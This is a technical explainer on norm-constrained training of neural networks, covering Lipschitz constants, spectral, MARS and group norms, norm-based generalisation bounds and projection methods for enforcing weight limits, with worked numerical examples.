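# Norm-Constrained Training of Neural Networks: Lipschitz and Group-Norm Limits, Training Fit and the Generalisation Gap

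## Training error, test error, weight norms and Lipschitz constants

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of labelled examples. Norm-constrained training also keeps the size of the weights, or their distance from where they started, below a fixed limit. The usual aim is a network that does about as well on new examples as on the ones it trained on. The limit can also make the network do worse on the training examples, so an experiment has to measure both effects to judge the limit.

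### Two errors and the gap between them

Training error is the fraction of the training examples that the network classifies wrongly. Test error is the same fraction on a separate set of examples that played no part in training. The real target is the error over the whole population that the examples come from, which nobody can measure directly. Experiments put the test set in its place, as *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) notes. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so

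test error = training error + generalisation gap.

Test error equals training error plus the generalisation gap, for any model on any data. This identity is useful for comparing two models. A norm limit lowers test error only when it shrinks the gap by more than it raises training error. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an unconstrained network has 0% training error and 8% test error, and that the same network under a norm limit has 6% and 10%. The limit has halved the gap, from 8 points to 4, but raised test error by 2 points.

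A predictor that ignores its input can have a generalisation gap of zero and still be useless. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, with equal numbers of images in each in both the training and test sets. A model that always answers "cat" is wrong on exactly 90% of both sets, so its gap is zero. An untrained network is in much the same position, and *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) uses it as an example of a small gap with a large test error. When the training error is zero, the gap equals the test error, which may be why people so often treat them as one quantity. Large unconstrained networks often reach zero training error or close to it. A network under a tight limit may not, and then the gap alone does not show how large the test error is.

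Terminology varies across the literature. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, notes that "generalization error" has at least two meanings, the test error and the test error minus the training error. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) prefers "generalization gap" for the difference but lists "generalization error" and "excess risk" as other names for it. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) also use "excess risk" in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. The gap in loss can also differ from the gap in error. For example, halving the weights and offsets of the last layer halves every class score, which changes the loss but not the error, because the highest score stays the highest.

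### Lipschitz constants and matrix norms

A limit needs a measure of size, and a common one comes from how strongly a function can react to its input. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number k satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ k ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The smallest such k is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. The predictor that always answers "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Small is therefore not good in itself: Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, remark that a constant near zero over the whole input space would mean an essentially useless function.

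For a layer that computes Wx + b, the offset b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ‖Wa‖ / ‖a‖ over all nonzero vectors a. This is the operator norm of W, and it depends on how length is measured. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) used three measures of length in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. For the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute entries, the operator norm is the largest absolute column sum of the matrix. For the infinity-norm, which is the largest absolute entry, it is the largest absolute row sum. For the 2-norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, it is the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm. Row and column sums need one pass over the matrix. The spectral norm takes more computation, usually a few rounds of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies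 a random vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most.

The largest absolute row sum is also called the MARS norm, for "maximum absolute row sum". *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) uses it to measure how far weights move in training. Two other common measures of a matrix's size, the Frobenius norm and the (2,1) group norm, are not operator norms. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of the matrix written as one long vector. The (2,1) group norm is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of groups of weights. Bartlett and colleagues define it over columns but apply it to the transposed weight matrix, so the groups are the rows of W, one for each output unit.

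The matrix W with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5) has a different size under each definition.

| Norm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm for the 1-norm | largest column sum, 4 + 5 | 9 |
| Operator norm for the 2-norm (spectral) | largest singular value, √45 | 6.71 |
| Operator norm for the infinity-norm (MARS) | largest row sum, 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Frobenius | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 25) | 7.07 |
| (2,1) over rows | 5 + 5 | 10 |

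In Euclidean length, W stretches the vector (1, 3) most, turning it into (15, 15) and increasing its length from 3.16 to 21.21, a factor of 6.71. In the 1-norm, it stretches (0, 1) most, turning a vector of length 1 into (4, 5), which has length 9. In the infinity-norm, it stretches (1, 1) most, turning a vector of length 1 into (7, 5), which has length 7. W would therefore satisfy a limit of 7 under the spectral or the MARS norm but exceed it under the other three. Comparing two experiments with the same numerical limit requires first checking which norm each one uses.

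Convolutional layers in image networks slide a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image. Such a layer is linear and can be written as a matrix, but the matrix repeats the kernel weights for every position, which complicates the definitions of the norms. The MARS norm is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights feeding any one output channel, so it does not depend on the size of the image. The (2,1) norm of the matrix grows with the image, so *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) defines it on the kernel instead. This version takes the Euclidean length of the weights across the input channels, then sums these lengths over all output channels and kernel positions. With a 1-by-1 kernel on a 1-by-1 image, it equals the matrix version over rows. With a 3-by-3 kernel on a 32-by-32 image, the paper's inequality implies that the matrix version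 is at least 341 times larger for the same weights.

### From one layer to a whole network

Lipschitz constants multiply along a chain. If f stretches distances by at most a factor a, and g by at most b, then g(f(x)) and g(f(y)) lie at most b times as far apart as f(x) and f(y), and hence at most ab times as far apart as x and y. The usual nonlinear steps do not raise the total, since the ReLU has a constant of 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a recent survey, prove the rule and correct two constants that earlier papers had given as 1: the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has a constant of 1/2, and the sigmoid 1/4. For a plain chain of n layers with ReLUs between them, then,

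Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖,

with the same operator norm throughout. Depth makes the right-hand side very sensitive. Twenty layers of norm 1.1 give a bound of 6.7, and twenty layers of norm 2 give more than a million.

Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input x to the output g(x) of a few layers. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants, and passing x through unchanged has a constant of 1. Gouk and colleagues used this in 2018 to show that a residual block has a constant of at most 1 plus the product of the constants inside it. For example, two inner layers of norm 0.5 give a bound of 1.25. This bound never falls below 1, however tight the limit on the inner layers, but the true constant can. If g(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2 and has a constant of 1/2, while the bound is 1.5.

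### How loose the product is

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, because the layers' worst cases need not coincide. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2 and the product is 4. Together, however, they return every input unchanged, so their Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

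Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated how much this misalignment lowers the true Lipschitz constant relative to the product of spectral norms. In an idealised case where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, each activation layer reduces the constant by a factor of about π. For a network with five linear layers, the true constant would then be at most about 1/97 of the product. They also trained small networks, with 20 units per layer, on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes very close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the search found 17. The product of Frobenius norms for the ten-layer network was over 7 million, because a modest excess over the spectral norm in each layer compounds.

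ReLUs are another reason the product of the layers' spectral norms can exceed a network's Lipschitz constant. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its slope is never steeper than 1. Two ReLU units and an output layer represent it exactly, but each of the two layers has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. Applying the function m times gives the same tent, but the product for the resulting network is 2ᵐ. The product is too large because the spectral norm counts both hidden units, which are never active at once. Shi and colleagues propose a modified product that leaves out combinations of active units that cannot occur, and it equals exactly 1 here. An ordinary cap of 1 on each layer's spectral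 norm would forbid these weights, even though the function's Lipschitz constant is only 1.

It would be better to limit the true constant, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network as the size grows. Khromov and Singh instead bounded it, using the steepest slope at any training example as a lower bound and the product as an upper bound. On a toy problem with three classes in a square, the bounds were 135.8 and 389.1, and a dense sample of a million points gave 144.2. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Their further checks suggest that the true constant is near the lower bound. When they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in ResNet18, a smaller network, the slopes increased by less than a factor of two.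 However, this evidence only covers inputs near the data, and the function could be much steeper far from any photograph.

Some guaranteed bounds are tighter than the product. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) compute them layer by layer for a chosen region of inputs. On a 30-layer network, the product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the region was 0.0015. Their bound came close to that slope once the region was small enough. Bounding the slope over a small region is easier than bounding it over the whole input space, so this comparison overstates how loose the product is as a global bound. The product remains in use because tighter bounds take more computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but potentially far too conservative.

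Limiting the norm of every layer caps the network's true Lipschitz constant, but the cap may be far above any value the network would have reached without it. Two networks with the same product of layer norms can differ greatly in how smooth they are.

### Size and distance, limits and penalties

The size of a weight matrix is a norm of W. Its distance from initialisation is a norm of W − W₀, where W₀ holds the weights at the start of training. The two can differ greatly. If the matrix in the table had started with rows (3, 4) and (0, 4), its distance from initialisation would be 1 in all five norms, while its size would be between 6.71 and 10. Bartlett and colleagues measure distance from a chosen reference matrix, and if that is the zero matrix, distance equals size.

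A norm limit, or constraint, is a hard bound such as ‖W‖ ≤ c that training must satisfy even if this raises the loss. It is usually enforced by projection, a step that moves weights outside the bound back inside it. A penalty instead adds a term such as λ‖W‖ to the loss, which discourages large norms but allows them when they lower the rest of the loss by enough. The two approaches are equivalent for linear models, but Gouk and colleagues show in their fine-tuning paper that this equivalence does not carry over to deep networks. An experiment with a penalty is therefore weak evidence about what a limit would do.

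## How limits on weight norms bound the generalisation gap

A hard limit has a theoretical advantage over a penalty because it fixes, before training, the set of networks that training can produce. The generalisation gap can then be bounded for every network in the set at once, which is necessary because the choice of network depends on the training examples. For a network chosen beforehand, training error is an average over random examples, so it is close to the error on the population. A trained network is chosen for its low error on those particular examples, so its training error is biased downwards, and this bias can be larger when the set is richer.

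### Random signs, margins and the ramp loss

Rademacher complexity measures richness by how well a set can match pure noise. Take n examples and toss a fair coin for each, giving signs σ₁, …, σₙ of +1 or −1. For a set H of functions, the complexity is

R(H) = average over the coin tosses of the largest value, over all h in H, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ).

With a single function in H, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. If H instead contains functions with every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, one of them equals 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere, so the complexity is 1/2. Standard networks without limits on their weight norms are close to this extreme, since they can fit random labels.

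The functions in H are losses, not class scores. Classification error can jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change in the scores, so theorists replace it with the ramp loss, which changes gradually with the margin m. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For a chosen γ > 0, the ramp loss is 1 if m is zero or less, 0 if m is at least γ, and 1 − m/γ in between. With γ = 2, an example with margin 0.5 has a ramp loss of 0.75, although the network classifies it correctly. The ramp loss is never below the classification error, and it changes by at most 1/γ per unit of margin.

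Bartlett and colleagues start from a standard result about this loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every network in the set satisfies

population error ≤ training ramp loss + 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the complexity of the ramp losses of the networks in the set. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.01, the last term is only 0.022, so nearly everything depends on R. If R is 1/2 or more, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the inequality is empty, since no error rate exceeds 1. A norm limit lowers R, but it can also raise the training ramp loss, even while training error stays at zero, by making the margins smaller.

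Rescaling a network's last layer changes its margins but not its predictions, so margins mean little without a measure of the weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound without weight norms would therefore be invalid. Bartlett and colleagues saw the same problem in practice in 2017, when they trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar in both cases, but once they divided the margins by the norm-based complexity given below, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller.

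### From covers to the 2017 bound

A norm-limited set contains infinitely many networks, but many of them give almost the same outputs on the training inputs. An ε-cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the set lies within ε of one on the list. The covering number N is the length of the shortest such list. For N functions with values between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most √(2 ln N / n), so the bound depends on the covering number only through its logarithm. Dudley's entropy integral combines the covers for all values of ε into one bound on R.

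Consider one linear layer with W weights and a (2,1) norm of at most b. Graf and colleagues build its cover from 2W very simple layers, chosen so that every permitted layer is a weighted average of them. An equal-weight average of k simple layers, with repeats allowed, can come within ε of any permitted layer once k is about ‖X‖²b²/ε², where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. There are two ways to count these averages. Each of the k places has 2W options, so there are at most (2W)ᵏ. Each simple layer also appears between 0 and k times, so there are at most (k + 1)²ᵂ. Taking logarithms gives

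ln N ≤ k ln(2W) and ln N ≤ 2W ln(1 + k).

The norm limit affects the bounds only through k. In the left-hand inequality, k appears outside the logarithm and the number of weights appears only inside it. In the right-hand inequality, the number of weights appears outside the logarithm and k only inside it.

Shifting every matrix in a set by the same fixed matrix does not change how many functions the cover needs. Therefore, b can limit the weights' distance from their initial values instead of their size, as long as the initial values do not depend on the training data.

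For a whole network, suppose that layer i has Lipschitz limit sᵢ and distance limit bᵢ. Replacing its weights with the nearest entry on the list causes a small error in its output, and the later layers can stretch that error by the product of their limits. The earlier layers can also have stretched the inputs that reach layer i by the product of theirs. Layer i therefore contributes bᵢ times every limit except its own. Dividing the permitted error among the layers as efficiently as possible produces the powers of 2/3 in the complexity of Bartlett and colleagues:

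R_A = (s₁ × … × s_L) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Their bound on the population error is, apart from constants and some logarithms, the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus ‖X‖ R_A / (γn). Since ‖X‖ grows like √n, four times as much data halves the second term. The width of the network appears only in a logarithm. A further step in the proof replaces the limits with norms measured after training. This loosens the bound slightly but extends it to networks trained without norm limits.

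Bartlett and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most r, the Rademacher complexity grows at least in proportion to r. Because of this lower bound, a better proof cannot remove the product of Lipschitz limits from the upper bound on Rademacher complexity. It might still shrink the factor that comes from the sum of group norms, which has no counterpart in the lower bound.

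Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro derived a similar bound using PAC-Bayes analysis, which starts from the average error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. Their bound has the same product of spectral norms but replaces the group norms with Frobenius norms and the square root of the width. Bartlett and colleagues showed that, up to logarithmic factors, this bound is never tighter than theirs. The standard norm-based bound in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still combines products of spectral norms, Frobenius norms and a margin.

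### A norm for convolutions and two bounds

The 2017 bound handles a convolution badly, because the (2,1) norm of the layer's matrix grows with the image. Graf and colleagues therefore limit their kernel version of the norm instead. For a kernel K, with i for the output channel, j for the input channel, and k and l for the position in the kernel, it is

‖K‖₂,₁ = Σ over i, k, l of √(Σ over j of K²ᵢⱼₖₗ).

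If every weight in a 3-by-3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels is 0.01, each of the 576 groups has length 0.08 and the norm is 46. On a 32-by-32 image, the matrix version of the same layer has a (2,1) norm of about 15,700. The 2017 bound grows in proportion to these norms, so it would be hundreds of times larger only because the matrix repeats the kernel's weights.

Graf and colleagues carry both ways of counting through to whole networks, including residual ones. In a plain chain of L layers with ReLUs, each layer enters through one number,

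Cᵢ = (4/γ) × (‖X‖/√n) × (s₁ × … × s_L) × bᵢ/sᵢ.

Their norm-driven bound on the Rademacher complexity is

4/n + (12H/√n) × √ln(2W) × [C₁^(2/3) + … + C_L^(2/3)]^(3/2),

where H is about ln n + 0.58 and W is the number of weights in the largest layer. Their parameter-driven bound is

(12/√n) × √(Σ 2Wᵢ [ln(1 + L²Cᵢ²) + ψᵢ]),

where Wᵢ is the number of weights in layer i and ψᵢ is a correction below 2.7. (The exact versions round Cᵢ^(2/3) and L²Cᵢ² up to whole numbers.) For fully connected networks without shortcuts, the norm-driven bound is almost that of Bartlett and colleagues. Graf and colleagues found a lapse in the 2017 proof, and repairing it multiplies the constant by 4/3 without changing how the bound grows.

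A tighter limit affects the two bounds very differently. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a ten-layer network has 100,000 weights per layer and is trained on 50,000 examples with a typical input length of 5. The margin γ is 1, and each layer's weights may move a distance of at most 50 from their starting values. We then lower the Lipschitz limit of every layer from 2 to 1.

| Quantity | Limit 2 | Limit 1 | Reduction |
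|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the Lipschitz limits | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024-fold |
| Cᵢ for each layer | 512,000 | 1,000 | 512-fold |
| Norm-driven bound | 34.6 million | 67,600 | 512-fold |
| Parameter-driven bound | 439 | 348 | 1.26-fold |

The norm-driven bound falls 512-fold because, with the distance limits fixed, the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ doubles when sᵢ halves. Halving the distance limits as well would make it fall 1,024-fold. The parameter-driven bound hardly changes but is still far smaller. Which bound is smaller depends mainly on whether L²Cᵢ² or the number of weights is larger. Here L²Cᵢ² is 100 million even under the tighter limit, while a layer has 100,000 weights. The norm-driven bound could be the smaller one for a very wide, shallow network with small norms.

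The example also assumes that the margin stays at 1, which may not happen in real training. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the margin changes at most twice as fast as the vector of scores, so two examples of different classes at distance r cannot both have a margin above r times the network's Lipschitz constant. Under the tighter limit, two images of different classes less than 1 apart cannot both reach a margin of 1. If the margin γ has to shrink 512-fold to keep the training ramp loss low, the norm-driven bound does not improve.

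### Peeling, MARS distance and the size of feature maps

Another family of proofs works without covers. Peeling removes the last layer from the Rademacher average, multiplies the result by a factor that depends on that layer's norm, and repeats this down to the input. In their fine-tuning paper, Gouk and colleagues adapted peeling to distances from pretrained weights. Let Bⱼ be a limit on the MARS norm of layer j, both before and after fine-tuning, and Dⱼ a limit on the MARS norm of the change. For losses between 0 and 1, their main theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

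expected loss ≤ training loss + 4cρM √ln(2d) × (D₁/B₁ + … + D_L/B_L) × (2B₁ × … × 2B_L) / √n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here c is the number of classes, ρ the Lipschitz constant of the loss, d the number of entries in an input, and M the largest absolute value an entry can take. Halving every distance limit halves the middle term. If all the distance limits are 0, the middle term is 0, as it should be, because the set then contains a single network. The proof splits each weight matrix into its pretrained part and its change. The pretrained weights do not depend on the fine-tuning data, so the part of their contribution left at the end of the proof averages to zero over the random signs.

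Peeling multiplies the bound by 2 for each layer, or by 1,024 for ten layers, even if every Bⱼ is 1. The early bound of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) has the same exponential factor. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) reduced this factor to roughly the square root of the depth for bounds that contain products of norms, and Gouk and colleagues note that the technique would help in some settings like theirs. The product of norms remains, and for Frobenius norms it can be very large. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, give the example of matrices with r equal singular values of 1. Each has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of √r. With r = 100 and ten layers, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the product of Frobenius norms is 10 billion.

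Gouk and colleagues proved a second version of their theorem for Frobenius distance, to compare the two distances under the same method of proof. The bound in the Frobenius version grows with the size of the feature maps, the image-like grids of numbers that pass between convolutional layers, for two reasons. First, the Frobenius norm of a layer's matrix includes every copy of every kernel weight, so doubling the height and width of the feature map doubles the norm. The MARS norm stays the same because a single row of the matrix contains each kernel weight at most once. Second, the proof adds up contributions from all the units in a layer. The sum of absolute weights already limits this total in the MARS version, but the Frobenius version adds a factor equal to the square root of the number of units. For a feature map with 64 channels and 32-by-32 positions, which has 65,536 units, that factor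 is 256. The Frobenius version multiplies the distance moved by one layer by such a factor for every later layer.

They then evaluated the bounds on a small network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MARS bound was orders of magnitude smaller than both the Frobenius bound and Long and Sedghi's spectral-norm bound. The comparison with Long and Sedghi is doubtful, because Gouk and colleagues write that bound with the full product of spectral norms as a factor, whereas Graf and colleagues give a form with the distance from initialisation and the number of weights together under a square root, and without that product outside the root. All three bounds were too loose to guarantee anything about test performance.

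### How far the bounds are from useful values

In a broader comparison in 2022, Graf and colleagues calculated about a dozen bounds from the measured norms of two convolutional networks, with 6 and 11 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 without norm limits or data augmentation. Both networks fitted the training data. Their test accuracies were 72.5% and 77.9%, so the true gaps were about 0.28 and 0.22. Every bound exceeded 1 and was therefore vacuous.

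The smallest values came from the two bounds that depend mainly on the number of parameters, one by Lin and Zhang (2019) and the other their own. Even these could not have been close to useful. The 6-layer network has about 2.4 million weights, and the parameter-driven bound would still be 117 if its square bracket were only 1 for every layer. In the ten-layer example above, reducing the same bound from 348 to 1 would take about 6 billion training examples.

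Among the norm-driven bounds, the kernel-norm bound was smaller than that of Bartlett and colleagues, as expected. The peeling bounds worsened most with depth. Between 6 and 11 layers, the product of Lipschitz constants grew much less than the product of Frobenius norms or of MARS norms. The MARS bound was the tightest on MNIST, but that network had only two layers of weights. A MARS limit keeps its advantage on large feature maps, but the product of MARS norms can grow quickly with depth.

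Graf and colleagues also discuss a 2021 bound by Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, which measures a convolution by its effect on the worst patch of an image rather than the whole image. Bounds from the two approaches grow at similar rates. The 2021 bound depends less on the number of classes, which helps when there are very many, but it has larger constants and is more sensitive to outliers in the data. Its main version also replaces worst-case products with quantities measured on the training data, which are typically much smaller.

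A vacuous bound guarantees nothing about test error, but it might still rank networks correctly. Graf and colleagues prefer the norm-driven bound to the smaller parameter-driven one as a measure of capacity because it responds to norm limits. It stayed above 100 million even in their tightly constrained training runs. However, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that norm-based bounds can move in the opposite direction to generalisation performance, and some researchers doubt that any bound covering a whole set of networks at once can explain why trained networks generalise.

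### What bounds of 2025 and 2026 improve

The main advance in recent bounds is accounting for low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and trained weight matrices often have many singular values close to zero. Ledent and colleagues measure how close a matrix is to low rank with the sum of its singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 2. As p approaches 0, the sum approaches the rank. For singular values 1, 1 and 0.01, the sum at p = 0.5 is 2.1, which is close to 2, the number of large singular values.

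The proof splits each weight matrix at a singular-value threshold. The part with large singular values has low rank, so a few parameters describe it, and the proof covers it by counting parameters. The part with small singular values has a small Frobenius norm, and the proof covers it with a norm-based argument. At p = 0, a rank-10 layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs counts as roughly 20,000 parameters instead of a million. At larger values of p, the bound again depends on the product of spectral norms. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training.

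Ledent and colleagues tested their bound on fully connected networks for MNIST, with hidden layers 300 to 700 units wide. As width increased, accuracy and the gap stayed about constant, while all the bounds grew. Theirs grew most slowly, as it also did for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every spectral norm held at 1. The MNIST networks were favourable cases, because the team encouraged low rank with extra linear layers and strong weight decay. The plotted values also leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they cannot be compared with 1. Ledent and colleagues describe the bounds as vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimised.

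A spectral limit alone does not lower rank, so norm-constrained training does not automatically benefit from this advance. For example, the identity matrix of width 1,000 has spectral norm 1 and rank 1,000. Where the optimal p is 0, as it often was for the convolutional layers in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the improvement comes from counting fewer parameters, and the norms affect the bound only through logarithms.

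*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) extends earlier upper and lower bounds on Rademacher complexity to norm-limited networks with arbitrary activation functions. A norm-limited set includes every network that satisfies the limits, even those training would never find. Some researchers instead consider smaller sets. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) cites work by Sachs and colleagues (2023) on the complexity of sets that depend on the data and the training algorithm.

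Researchers have obtained bounds below 1 by other means. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy directly optimised a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with random weights, and others have compressed the trained network before computing a bound. A 2022 result by Biggs and Guedj, which Ledent and colleagues single out, is the closest to a norm limit. It uses Frobenius norms without an extra factor for width and gives values below 1 in several cases. However, it covers only two-layer networks with certain smooth activation functions, and it replaces the network's own training error with the average training error of randomly drawn networks.

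## Enforcing a norm limit during gradient training

The bounds in the previous section apply to a trained network only if its final weights satisfy the norm limits. Ordinary gradient training does not ensure this, because it lets the norms grow freely. Norm-constrained training must therefore keep the weights within the limits or bring them back when they exceed them. The method used affects how well the network fits its training data, so the same numerical limit can reduce training fit by different amounts in two experiments.

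### Update, measure, project

In 2018, Gouk and colleagues described a simple method that works with common optimisers. Each training step has three parts:

1. The optimiser updates all the weights as usual.
2. The program computes the operator norm of each layer's matrix.
3. If a norm exceeds the limit λ, the program multiplies that matrix by λ/‖W‖, which brings the norm down to exactly λ. Otherwise it leaves the matrix alone.

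The same λ applies to every layer, so a plain chain of d layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most λᵈ.

This is a radial projection, because it shrinks the whole matrix by one factor. An orthogonal projection replaces the matrix with the nearest permitted one in Euclidean distance. For a spectral limit, it splits W into its singular values and their directions, lowers every singular value above the limit to the limit, and puts the matrix back together. For example, suppose the spectral limit is 2 and the matrix is diag(3, 1), which has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Radial projection multiplies everything by 2/3 and gives diag(2, 0.67), while orthogonal projection lowers only the larger singular value and gives diag(2, 1).

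In this small example the two projections move the weights almost equally far, by 1.05 and 1. The difference grows with the number of singular values. If a matrix has one singular value of 3 and 99 of 1, orthogonal projection still moves it by 1, but radial projection moves it by 3.46, because it also shrinks the 99 singular values that were already within the limit. Gouk and colleagues describe their radial step as going to the closest permitted matrix in the operator norm. That is correct, but it is no reason to prefer the radial step, because diag(2, 0.67) and diag(2, 1) are both at distance 1 from diag(3, 1) in the spectral norm.

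The choice of projection can matter however long training runs. Suppose that the loss is half the squared Euclidean distance between W and diag(3, 1). Under a spectral limit of 2, the best weights are diag(2, 1), with a loss of 0.50. Gradient descent with orthogonal projection converges to them, and Graf and colleagues cite a general guarantee of this kind for strictly convex losses. With radial projection, gradient descent moves away from diag(2, 1) even if it starts there, because each update raises the first entry above 2 and the rescaling then shrinks both entries. For any step size below 1, the weights settle at diag(2, 0.67), with a loss of 0.56. The limit accounts for 0.50 of this loss, and the radial projection adds the other 0.06.

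Orthogonal projection takes more computation than radial projection because it needs every singular value above the limit and the corresponding directions, while radial projection needs only the largest singular value. Spectral capping, a recent technique for transformers, approximates orthogonal projection using only matrix multiplications.

### Finding the spectral norm of a convolution

Summing absolute kernel weights gives a convolution's exact operator norm for the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. The spectral norm is harder to compute. A layer with 3-by-3 kernels and 64 input and output channels has 36,864 weights, but its full matrix for a 32-by-32 image has 4.3 billion entries.

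Gouk and colleagues run the power method without building this matrix. Multiplying a vector by W is the same as applying the convolution, and multiplying by the transpose is the same as applying the transposed convolution, which training already uses to send gradients backwards. One round of both steps takes about as much computation as passing a single input forwards and backwards through the layer. The calculation also accounts for the layer's padding and its stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time. After the last round, the estimate of the norm is ‖Wx‖/‖x‖, where x is the current vector.

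This estimate is never too high, since the spectral norm is the largest value the ratio can take, but it is too low until the method converges. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 3 and 999 of 1, and the starting vector has equal components along all the singular directions. The estimate is 1.00 at the start, 1.26 after one round, 2.82 after two and 3.00 after three. With a limit of 2, a program that stopped after one round would leave this layer unchanged. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together.

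Earlier, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) and Miyato and colleagues (2017) avoided the full matrix by flattening the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and using the spectral norm of that. This is the wrong quantity because the flattened matrix describes what the layer does to one isolated patch of the image, but neighbouring patches overlap, so each pixel affects several outputs. For example, a single 3-by-3 kernel in which every weight is 1 flattens to a row of nine ones, with a spectral norm of 3. If the image wraps around at its edges, however, the kernel turns an image of all ones into an image of all nines, and the layer's norm is 9. For ten such layers, the product of the flattened norms would be too small by a factor of 59,049. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen single kernels and found very different values every time.

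Orthogonal projection requires more than the largest singular value. Graf and colleagues used a method by Sedghi and colleagues that finds all the singular values of a convolution, provided that the image wraps around and the stride is 1. Under these conditions, a Fourier transform separates the layer into independent small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, with a row for every output channel and a column for every input channel. Together, their singular values are those of the layer. In the example with 64 channels, the program decomposes 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows and columns. A stride of 2 skips every second position, which mixes the frequencies, so the layer no longer separates into one independent matrix per frequency.

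Graf and colleagues therefore gave every convolution a stride of 1 and shrank the feature maps with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Even so, the decompositions were the slowest part of training. Graf and colleagues think an extension to larger strides is possible but not straightforward.

Clipping the singular values of a convolution produces another convolution, but its kernel generally spreads over the whole image instead of a 3-by-3 window. Setting the weights outside the window to zero restores the kernel's size but may push some singular values back above the limit. Enforcing even a single spectral limit on a small kernel therefore requires alternating between clipping and zeroing.

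### Satisfying two limits at once

Graf and colleagues limited both the Lipschitz constant of each layer and its (2,1) distance from initialisation. Orthogonal projection for the (2,1) limit subtracts the same amount from each weight group's distance from its starting values, stopping at zero. If two groups have moved by 5 and 1 and the limit is 4, the projection reduces these distances to 4 and 0. Radial projection would give 3.33 and 0.67. Orthogonal projection can therefore return whole groups of weights to their starting values.

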